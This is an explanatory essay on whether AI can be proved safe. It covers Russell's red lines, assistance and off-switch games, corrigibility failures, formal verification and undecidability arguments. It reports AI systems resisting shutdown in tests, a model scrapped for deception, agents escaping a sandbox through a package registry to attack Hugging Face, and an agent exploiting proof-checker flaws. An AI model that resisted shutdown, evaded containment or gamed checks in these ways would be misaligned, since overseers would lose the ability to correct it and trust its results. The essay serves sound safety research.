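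One of Russell's own examples shows the problem. He told the senators about an American radio host who was suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely claimed that somebody had accused him of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist who received the answer had good reason not to take it as fact. Everyone agreed that the claim was false, but it was not defamation under the law that applied.

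A better legal definition would not be enough, because whether a sentence is defamatory depends on facts outside the machine. "The mayor took bribes" may be true of one mayor and false of another. To prove that a chatbot would never defame anyone, a developer would need either an accurate record of what every living person has done or a way to stop the chatbot from saying anything damaging about real people. The second might work, but it would also prevent the chatbot from summarising a criminal trial.

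### If red lines are all that anyone can prove

If developers could prove only that their systems obey the clearer red lines, they would have shown that a system doesn't copy itself or break into other computers. That is far less than the safety Russell asked developers to demonstrate in December 2023, but those two lines matter more than the others because they help keep mistakes reversible. A system that can't copy itself or enter other machines stays where its operators put it, so they have a better chance of switching it off when something else goes wrong.

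This would justify a narrower principle. Developers would have to prove before release that people will be able to correct the system's mistakes, and the law would deal with most other harms afterwards. The 2025 list is compatible with this principle, since Russell and his colleagues would choose between advance requirements and later penalties based on how severe a harm is and how feasible it is to prevent.

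The narrower principle doesn't cover persuasion, which is a serious gap. A system confined to one data centre could still talk people into leaving it on or giving it more access. Russell reminded the Munich audience that dictators "achieved power through speech". A red line against seeking power might cover this, but the article on the OECD's site shows how hard such a rule is to draft. One version it suggests would forbid any action that leaves a system with a substantially greater ability to achieve goals in future. That would also forbid an assistant from installing a better search tool to answer a harmless question.

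Russell hopes that red lines will have a wider benefit, because developers would have to learn to make AI predictable in order to comply. Whether they would have to learn this depends on how they comply. A company might prove that its model can't copy itself by running it on hardware that blocks access to the model's own files. This would be valuable protection, but the company would learn nothing about the model's goals.

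Even the narrower principle may be too demanding for current technology. The article on the OECD's site considers whether developers can prove that systems based on large language models will stay within a red line, and concludes that "probably they cannot". It points out that the models are opaque and imitate people, so a successful analysis would probably show that they cross the line. A rule limited to red lines could therefore keep today's language models off the market as effectively as a demand for complete safety.

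## Can a machine be designed so that its benefit to people is provable?

Russell doubts that anyone can prove a giant black box safe, so he wants engineers to build a different kind of machine, whose design makes a proof possible. Such a machine is also his answer to Turing's prediction. He thinks people can stay in control of machines more capable than themselves if the machines' only aim is to give people what they want and the machines are unsure what that is.

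In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell repeats three principles from *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its evidence about them comes ultimately from human behaviour. By preferences, he means everything people care about in how the future turns out, including things they have never put into words.

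This uncertainty separates the design from the standard model. Like the gods who granted King Midas's wish, a machine that is sure of its objective has no reason to listen when somebody shouts "stop". If it is unsure what people want, it can treat the shout as evidence of their wishes. Russell calls this uncertainty "crucial to building AI systems of arbitrary intelligence that are provably beneficial". An AI system is provably beneficial if its design permits a mathematical proof, under stated assumptions, that people are better off with it.

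### A game with one hidden preference

Russell and three co-authors turned these principles into a mathematical model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016). Researchers now usually call the model an assistance game.

The game has two players, a person and a machine. It starts with a random situation and a random value of θ, a parameter that describes the person's preferences. The person knows θ, but the machine has only the probability of each possible value. In each round, both players see the situation and choose an action, and both receive the same reward, which depends on the situation, the two actions and θ. The situation then changes before the next round. A solution is a pair of strategies with the highest expected total reward.

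Because the reward is the person's own, the machine doesn't acquire her tastes. If it sees her make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee for itself. The shared reward also gives the machine a reason to learn and the person a reason to teach, even though neither behavior is programmed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use office supplies as an example. A person makes two items, and then the machine makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each kind. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. On her own, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a machine that saw this would probably conclude that she much prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, for a total of 47.84. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, and the machine can infer that she has little preference between them. It then makes 50 of each, for a total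 of 51. A good teacher therefore sometimes accepts slightly less value from her own work, and a machine that doesn't expect this will misread her preferences.

### The off-switch game

The same four researchers then used an assistance game to study Turing's passing remark about turning off the power. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the machine is considering one action, whose value to the person, U, may be positive or negative. The person knows U, but the machine doesn't.

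The machine moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it, which yields U, or switch the machine off, which yields 0.

A rational person allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, so it is never worse than the other two options. If the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to it being negative, waiting is strictly better than both. This is the main theorem, a version of the familiar result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Here the information is the person's decision about the switch.

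Suppose, using invented numbers, that the machine thinks an action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. Acting at once yields 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching itself off yields 0. If the person never makes a mistake, waiting for her decision yields 6 on average, because she allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad.

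Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She blocks some good actions and lets some bad ones through, so waiting yields 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e. Waiting is still better than switching off if she is wrong less than about 43 per cent of the time.

A machine has less reason to wait when it assigns a higher probability to the action being good. If that probability is 0.9, acting at once yields 7 and waiting yields 9 − 11e, so waiting is better only if e is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent.

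| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Switching off | Waiting | Waiting is best if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14e | 43% of the time |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 − 11e | 18% of the time |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% of the time |

The more confident the machine is, the less human error it tolerates before it stops waiting for the person's decision. What it does instead also becomes more dangerous. If it doesn't trust the person's judgement, it switches itself off at a confidence of 0.6 but goes ahead without asking at 0.9 or 0.99.

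A machine is sometimes right to go ahead without giving a person the chance to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the child has very poor judgement.

They also derive a general formula for a machine whose belief about U follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is:

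Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, and E[π′(U)] is the average slope of that curve, which measures how closely her choices follow the action's real value. C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains from her judgement, which grows with the machine's uncertainty. The second is what it would lose if her interruptions were random. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) solved the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

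Designers can't fix the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible. In the calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### How much does the theorem prove?

If the person makes no errors, the off-switch game provides a proof of benefit. Waiting never yields less than 0, so she is never worse off than with the machine switched off. This holds even if the machine's probabilities are badly wrong, because she blocks every harmful action herself.

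Real people are less reliable, and the game is simple in other ways too. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines three of its assumptions: the players play only once, the person is rational, and asking her has no downside. It shows that small changes to any of these can produce a machine that resists correction. For example, the delay from asking usually does some harm when a decision is urgent. In the 0.9 case, waiting for an error-free person is worth only 2 more than acting immediately, so a machine that expected a loss of 3 from the delay would act without her.

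Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the machine in their game can learn about U only from the person's decision, which is another limitation. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, investigate U and then decide for itself. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives two more reasons why a machine might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

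### A machine that has learned enough

The machine loses its incentive to wait as its uncertainty disappears. A machine that has watched somebody for years might become 99 per cent sure of what she wants and then overrule her, because she chooses wrongly 5 per cent of the time. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference.

If the machine's 99 per cent estimate is accurate, she should want it to overrule her, because acting yields 9.7 on average and waiting for her yields about 9.4. She might still object, because people may value having the last word for its own sake. Russell could reply that this wish is a preference too, so a machine that serves all her preferences should take it into account. That reply works if the machine has learned that she has the wish and how strong it is.

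The serious danger is a machine that is confident and wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on a person's preferences. The person knows which and can advise the machine. But in one machine out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the machine calculates that the disastrous action is worth +54.

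The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person advises. More evidence about her preferences doesn't help, because the mistake is in the formula that turns those preferences into rewards. Disaster follows in 5 per cent of games, and the resulting losses average 2.5 across all games. The person can gain at most 2 in any game, so she should expect to lose overall. An off switch doesn't change this if the machine decides for itself whether to obey, because under the faulty formula it will choose to carry on.

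Carey then hard-coded the machine to obey the switch, which raised the expected result to 0.9. But when he also let the machine avoid situations where the person could use the switch, the faulty machine did so, and the expected result was a loss again. A large reward for shutting down was no better, because even the correctly programmed machine then switched itself off.

One remedy would be a machine that stays uncertain about everything that might matter, including its own formulas. Carey replies that nobody can compute with every possible world and every possible set of values, so engineers would have to use shortcuts, any of which could contain the fatal mistake. He would rather have a small, separate shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is faulty, with code simple enough for engineers to verify. He thinks such a module could quite feasibly fit into an assistance game,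 so his criticism is a reason to add to Russell's design, not necessarily to abandon it.

A wrong model of the person can do similar damage. Suppose the machine that is 90 per cent sure of its action believes that she errs a quarter of the time, when she really errs only 5 per cent of the time. It will act without asking her. If it is also overconfident and the correct probability is 60 per cent, acting yields −2 on average, whereas asking would have yielded 5.3. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) likewise concludes that an assistance-game machine with inaccurate starting beliefs may ignore the instructions that would correct its most important errors.

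Getting the model right is hard because the same action can mean different things. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the machine should learn from an action depends on the person's whole strategy, including what she would have done if her preferences had been different. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measured the effect in a cooking game with three ingredients and four recipes. The machine and a simulated person made the right dish more than 90 per cent of the time when the person chose actions that helped the machine learn. They succeeded about 70 per cent of the time when she acted rationally but as if she were alone, and about 40 per cent when she also made mistakes.

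### When the machine knows more than the person

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything the machine knows. This assumption is least likely to hold for the systems Russell worries about most. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, again including Russell, dropped it in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024).

In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer has the old or the new operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the deletion code suits the old system or the new one, but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

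| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best strategy is to allow the code on the new system and refuse it on the old one, which yields 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She can then infer from the question that the code is new, so she allows it only on the new system, which raises the average to 7/4. The best possible assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational person, even though it shares her goal exactly.

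Garber and colleagues also prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. If her knowledge or its ability to tell her things improves only partly, the assistant may defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, the best assistant asks about both kinds of code when she knows only roughly which system she has, but when she knows exactly, it asks about one kind and runs the other without asking.

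Garber and colleagues argue that the assistant's behaviour matters even though it gives the person the highest possible payoff. Their reason is that the payoff in a model may leave out some of what people care about, in which case a machine that avoids shutdown to maximise it is a worry. They also cite *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), in which Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues found that an assistant can have a reason to tamper with what the person observes.

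Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes a rival design that makes deference an explicit goal instead of relying on the machine's uncertainty to produce it. The machine has five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch available to them, telling the truth, limiting its side effects on the world, and doing its task. Nayebi proves that such a machine accepts correction in the game with hidden information, and extends the guarantees to games with many steps. The design makes the machine somewhat less useful. In the file example, a machine that put deference first would presumably ask every time and get 1 instead of 7/4. That loss seems worth accepting when a mistake could be irreversible, but engineers would still have to express "defer" and "limit side effects" in a form the machine could follow.

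### Whose preferences?

The machine described so far serves one person. A powerful system would affect billions of people who want incompatible things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), another paper Russell co-wrote, points out that the impossibility theorems of voting theory apply here. These theorems show that no way of combining people's rankings meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions, and that people can often get a better result by misreporting what they want.

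One of the games that Fickinger and colleagues study begins with people choosing among several options to show what they like. The machine then maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs. A person could mislead the machine by choosing an option she doesn't want, but she would have to live with that choice for a while. The researchers examine how far having to do so discourages lying.

Asked about the diversity of human values in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replied that it was "far from impossible to handle". He gave the example of a machine that maximises the sum of utilities for all of humanity. He is right that this rule is workable in a model, but many people would reject it. If an action is worth +10 to each of three people and −20 to a fourth, the sum is +10, so under this rule the machine should go ahead. The machine could therefore be proved to benefit people in total and still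 harm the fourth person. The proof would also need a way to compare one person's gain with another's loss, and economists and philosophers have argued about such comparisons for more than a century.

Russell also told Noema that moral dilemmas are different from survival, since machines could get most dilemmas wrong without causing a catastrophe. This is his better answer, because nearly everyone prefers not to die. Proving that a machine won't cause extinction would therefore require much less agreement about values than proving that it benefits people overall.

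### From a few goals to 10^400

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, typically with ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, tried a much bigger one in *AssistanceZero* (2025). A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. Each block that either player places or removes correctly earns +1, and each incorrect action earns −1.

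A standard reinforcement-learning method failed. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated prediction from action. They trained a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next move, and used the predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. They adapted the search from AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go.

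The assistant also needed a model of the person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues built one by recording five people over 18 building sessions and combining imitation of their moves with planning. Working with this simulated person, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections, removing other misplaced blocks after they had removed one or two like them.

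This is good evidence that assistance games can work on a much larger scale than critics expected. It is weaker evidence about control, because the study measured help with building and the assistant had no off switch to protect or disable. Laidlaw and colleagues also noticed that a designer can easily lose the safety benefit. In one attempt to make the standard method learn, they rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warned that this could be dangerous because it might give the assistant a reason to stop the person from building.

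*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) also makes some progress on guarantees. It presents two efficient algorithms for a repeated assistance game, one for the person and one for the machine. Together they guarantee an average reward of at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. But the guarantee requires the person to follow their algorithm, which few people will do. It also doesn't rule out a rare disaster, as long as the average reward is high enough.

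### Perfect alignment and trained models

In early October 2026, OpenAI had just scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA, he added that people imagine the only solution is a machine that is perfectly aligned with them and knows exactly what they want, which he called unattainable. He said he had first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. He also thought it was a mistake to treat alignment as something developers do once before leaving a system to run on its own.

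His remark is compatible with provably beneficial AI, since assistance games are for machines that don't know exactly what people want. But it makes the proof harder. If the machine will always be partly wrong about people, somebody has to prove that people are better off with it anyway. The off-switch theorem proves this for one decision and a person who never errs. Nobody has proved it for a powerful machine that serves many fallible people over a long time.

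Existing language models are even further away, because their usual training doesn't make them uncertain about a user's goals in the way Russell's design requires. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) cites tests in which several leading models of that year, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, resisted shutdown. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the part of the input that normally takes priority over the user's messages.

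Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers might train a language model with an assistance game. One model would play a user with a task that the assistant can't see, and the assistant would talk with it over many turns. Another model would then judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to deceive the simulated user, because the judge would know the real task. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge. This might well produce better assistants, but it would replace the real person in Russell's theory with two more language models, whose goals nobody can yet establish.

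Even a complete theorem about assistance games would describe only the best possible strategy. A network trained on such a game approximates that strategy, so its developer would still have to show a regulator that the approximation is close enough in situations that never came up in training.

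## Can the safety of an AI program be proved before it runs?

Tests cover only the situations that somebody has tried, and a powerful system will meet others. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do, in every case the specification covers. Turing gave one of the earliest examples in a three-page paper called *Checking a Large Routine* in June 1949, about two years before his lecture on machines taking control.

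### A program that multiplies by adding

Turing's routine calculates the factorial of a whole number n, written n!, which is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For example, 4! is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4, or 24. The routine can only add, so it multiplies by adding a number to itself repeatedly.

Filliâtre, in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, rewrites it for a modern verification tool. The program keeps two numbers: r, which starts at 0, and u, which starts at 1. As long as r is less than n, it multiplies u by r + 1 and then increases r by 1. When r reaches n, it stops and returns u. For n = 4, the numbers develop like this:

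| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| u | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 |

This run gives the right answer for 4, but it doesn't prove that the program works for other numbers. The proof for every n depends on one claim, that u equals r! at the start of each round. Programmers call such a claim an invariant. It is true at the start because r is 0, u is 1 and 0! is 1 by definition. Each round keeps it true because r! multiplied by r + 1 is (r + 1)!. When the program stops, r equals n, so u must equal n!. The program must stop because n − r is a whole number that falls by 1 in each round and can't go below 0.

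The proof covers infinitely many values of n without trying any of them. In *A large routine*, Wiedijk credits Turing with the main concepts behind the best approach to program verification known today, for which Tony Hoare developed a logic twenty years later.

Even this proof can mislead a careless user. Filliâtre's version lets u be a whole number of any size. Wiedijk also gives a version in the programming language C, where u can't exceed 2,147,483,647 on most computers. The value of 12! is below that limit, but 13! is 6,227,020,800, so the C program goes wrong at n = 13. The theorem is still true, but it assumes whole numbers of unlimited size, which the C program doesn't use.

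### A kernel and a compiler

Verification also works for some programs that people depend on. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls how other programs use a computer's memory and devices. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years and uncovered more than a hundred bugs. Later proofs showed that the kernel stops programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission.

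Xavier Leroy similarly proved that CompCert, a compiler, preserves a program's meaning when it translates the programmer's code into instructions that a processor can carry out. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah fed randomly generated programs to eleven compilers and found errors in all of them. In CompCert, they found errors only in the parts that the proof didn't cover.

These proofs are reliable only if their assumptions are true. The seL4 proofs assume that the processor behaves as specified. In 2018 researchers revealed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in common processors that let one program obtain another's secrets by measuring small differences in timing. The proofs gave no protection against these attacks because their model of the processor left out such timing.

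Klein and Leroy also had two advantages that an AI developer lacks. Each knew exactly what his program was supposed to do, and each could analyse its human-written code line by line.

### World model, specification and verifier

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and 13 others proposed extending this kind of proof to AI. They called their approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

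- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which supplies a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, for example, the world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise change a patient's blood sugar, with a range of values for differences between patients. The specification might require the chance of dangerously low blood sugar to stay under one in a million per day. The verifier would have to prove that the pump's control program meets this limit for every patient and every sequence of meals that the model allows.

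The world model is the main addition to ordinary verification. Turing's routine only has to produce a number, but the pump's safety depends on what happens in the patient's body. Dalrymple and his colleagues thought a determined effort could put the approach into practice fairly soon.

One advantage is that nobody has to understand the AI that designs the control program. A large, opaque network could produce a simple program and a proof, and the verifier would reject any program whose proof failed. People would have to trust the verifier, which can be a small program, but not the network.

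### Computers that refuse unproved software

Russell would like to build the check into hardware. He told the senators in July 2023 that policing the spread of software seemed essentially impossible, so a careless or malicious developer could ignore a rule about deployment. Chips are easier to control because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars.

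Russell therefore suggested that computers might inspect every program before running it. At first they would look for the digital signature of an authorised producer, as many web browsers already do. But a signature only identifies who made a program. In his more robust version, each program would come with a proof of its safety, which the hardware would check.

The technique is called proof-carrying code, and Russell credits it to a 1997 paper by George Necula. The computer's owner sets a rule, for example that a program must never touch memory belonging to another program. The supplier finds a proof that the program obeys the rule. The computer checks each step of the proof against the code, so the owner doesn't have to trust the supplier. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. If somebody tampers with the program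 so that it breaks the rule, the proof no longer matches the code and the computer will not run it.

Russell sees an advantage in avoiding a cumbersome licensing authority. However, somebody still has to decide which rule a program must be proved to obey, and most of the political argument would be about that decision.

The program that runs a language model consists largely of additions and multiplications, and it might easily satisfy a rule about memory. A harmless model and a dangerous one can use exactly the same program, because they differ in the billions of numbers that the program reads. A useful proof would have to cover those numbers, and nobody knows how to write one. Existing chips would also still run any program. Russell admitted that the change to new machines would be "a huge lift", though he thought software companies could speed it up by releasing new versions that ran only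 on those machines.

### The argument that proof is impossible

Turing also supplied the main argument against proving AI safe. In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), he showed that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol. Computer scientists usually state the result in an equivalent form, known as the halting problem: no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

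To see why, suppose somebody has written a perfect checker for this question. A second programmer can use it to write a program called Contrary, which reads the text of a program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When Contrary is given its own text, the checker's answer is about Contrary itself, and Contrary does the opposite. The checker is wrong either way, so it wasn't perfect.

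In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this result to harm. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any program would harm people. For any program T, we could write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so the checker could solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no perfect harm checker can exist.

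Alfonseca and colleagues also cite a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. They take it to mean that no general method can detect any property that some programs have and others lack. They conclude that people might not even be able to tell when a machine had become superintelligent.

Rice's theorem concerns only the results that a program computes. Other properties can be easy to detect, such as whether a program has fewer than 100 lines. Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that escaping from a container is something a program does while it runs, not a result it computes. Fox (2024) also argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether people can detect traits such as being moral or contained.

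Kang and Kim derive the impossibility result directly from the halting problem, without Rice's theorem. They assume only that at least one unsafe program exists, and that running a harmless calculation first neither causes a violation nor prevents the unsafe program from causing one afterwards.

Greater intelligence would not remove the limit. Fox argues that no machine that obeys the laws of physics, however intelligent, can compute anything that Turing's machines couldn't. Kang and Kim prove a related result about AI systems that search for security flaws. A system that stops after a fixed number of attempts will always find nothing wrong with infinitely many unsafe programs. A better system finds more flaws in the same number of attempts, but it still can't prove a program safe by finding none.

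Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument to superintelligence by also assuming that a superintelligent machine could simulate every possible program and would take the state of the world as its input. Predicting whether it would do harm would then be as hard as predicting this for all programs. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think it useless here because people would want superintelligence to deal with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

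### Why a particular program can still be provable

A developer who wants to deploy one program needs a proof for that program, not a method that works for all programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, gives the example of Pythagoras' theorem, which has a proof even though no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Turing evidently saw no conflict either, because thirteen years after showing that no method could solve the halting problem for all programs, he proved that his factorial routine halts.

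Russell's rule also doesn't require the perfect checker that the theorem rules out, one that would approve every safe program and reject every unsafe one. If developers bear the burden of proof, a regulator can approve the programs that come with a valid proof and reject all the others, including some that are safe. This is possible because checking a finished proof always takes a finite number of steps. Kang and Kim note that some safe programs have no proof of safety in a given mathematical theory. Under Russell's rule these programs would never run, a consequence he accepts with "so be it."

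Some machines can run any program, but CSER replies that engineers could design an AI system not to do so. This reply was stronger in 2021 than it is today, because AI agents now routinely write and run their own code.

A stronger reply is that engineers can sometimes prove a container secure without knowing what is inside. The seL4 kernel runs whatever programs its users load, and its proofs show that it limits what those programs can do to one another, without anyone having to predict what they will do. Alfonseca and colleagues are therefore wrong to suggest that strict containment always requires simulating the contents. Their argument is much stronger when applied to harm in general, because a system that never leaves its container could still give people disastrous advice.

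Unlike Turing's machines, real computers also have limited memory, so in principle someone could prove a real program safe by checking every state the computer can be in. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* why this is little help. One million bits of memory, a tiny amount today, can be in 2 to the power of 1,000,000 states, while the largest number they treat as manageable is around 2 to the power of 80. A practical proof needs a method that avoids checking states one by one, such as Turing's invariant.

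Melo and colleagues suggest building AI systems from parts already proved safe, and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. They also describe how to get a guarantee from an ordinary neural network. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, so a second program, which they call a judge, can check each output before it has any effect. If an output fails the check, the system returns a harmless default instead. This guarantee depends entirely on the judge, and nobody knows how to write one that detects every harmful output.

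Safety is also harder to guarantee when a model works as an agent, feeding its outputs back in as inputs. This loop might never end, so a judge that waits for the final result might never inspect anything. Melo and colleagues would force the loop to end after a set number of steps. That makes it possible in principle to determine whether the agent is safe, though the answer might take far too long to compute. They acknowledge that the limit doesn't make an agent safe.

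### When a valid proof is not enough

Kang and Kim describe the problem in terms of logic. "This program is unsafe" is a Σ₁ statement, meaning a statement that something exists, in this case an input that makes the program misbehave. An attacker can prove it by finding one such input. "This program is safe" is a Π₁ statement, which here means a statement about every input and every number of steps. Successful tests cannot prove it unless they cover every case, so a defender needs a general proof.

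They use OpenAI's breakout of July 2026 as an illustration. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment its agents were working in, but the agents combined several previously unknown weaknesses and got out through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design systems that contain agents so that a proof of safety exists before deployment. This is very close to Russell's rule, but it requires a proof about the container, which is a more realistic goal than a proof about the agents' intentions. They name four conditions that must hold before such a proof guarantees a safe system in practice:

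| Condition | What could happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | The checker approves an invalid proof |
| The mathematical theory behind the proof is consistent | The theory allows a valid proof of something false |
| The definitions express what people mean by safety | The program meets its specification and is still dangerous |
| The mathematical model fits the deployed system | The model is safe but the real system isn't |

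Proof checkers can contain bugs. Lean, a widely used checker, received several corrections in 2026 after AI systems helped to find flaws in its kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is valid. An OpenAI agent used one of these flaws to "prove" a falsehood in two ways. Such flaws would be a serious problem if a developer rewarded an AI system for every proof the checker accepted, because the system might learn to exploit them instead of finding valid proofs. Sending each proof to a second, independently written checker would greatly reduce this danger.

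Inconsistency is the least of these worries. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so we always have to take something on trust. But nearly all of mathematics rests on the same few theories, and thousands of people would have noticed a contradiction in them that was easy to find.

The definitions and the model are more likely to fail, and only people who compare them with the real world can find the mistake. In its tests, OpenAI treated the registry as a channel for fetching software, but attackers could also make the real registry send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim observe that a proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped. The C version of Turing's routine fails at n = 13 for a similar reason.

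### Specifying harm

A compiler's specification comes from the definition of its programming language, but no comparable definition exists for harm. Developers can state some of Russell's red lines as exact rules about a computer, for example that a system may open network connections only through a particular gateway. They can't yet do this for a rule against manipulating people, because whether a message manipulates someone depends on what that person believes and wants.

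A specification can also be wrong without anybody noticing. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines an AI tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. In mathematics this is only a nuisance, because the mathematician can correct the statement and try again, but a gap in a safety specification might not be noticed until there is an accident.

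This objection is decisive against a proof that a general-purpose system will never cause harm, but much weaker against proofs of narrower properties. A proof that an AI system can't change its own access rights would be useful even if it left many other dangers unaddressed.

### Modelling the world

Andrew Dickson, in a 2024 critique of formal verification for AI safety, argued that a proof applies to a system of symbols and not to the physical world. He thought the most feared AI threats involve things far too complex to model accurately. Proving a new DNA sequence harmless, for instance, would require predicting what it would do inside a human body.

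A model doesn't have to be accurate in every detail if its assumptions are cautious. An engineer can prove that a bridge is strong enough without predicting the traffic, by assuming a heavier load than it will ever carry. Similarly, Dalrymple and his colleagues suggested that a world model could assume that people are trying to defeat the safety measures.

In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) consider excessive caution a serious weakness of models that assume the worst case. If a self-driving car must avoid every collision no matter what other drivers do, it can never go out on the road. The model therefore has to exclude some behaviour as unrealistic, and the proof does not guarantee safety if that behaviour occurs.

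A better option is to limit what the system can do, so that the model can be simple. Engineers may be unable to predict the effects of a new DNA sequence, but they could plausibly prove that a DNA-synthesis machine makes only sequences on an approved list. Biologists would still have to judge which sequences belong on the list. This works for laboratory equipment, but an assistant that may send any message to anyone can affect the world in too many ways for a simple model to cover.

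### Networks too large to analyse

Researchers have proved useful facts about small neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford studied networks designed to warn pilots of possible collisions. They proved, for example, that most of these networks would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead, within a certain distance, and approaching. Each network had about 13,000 adjustable numbers. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described to the senators had 175 billion, more than 13 million times as many.

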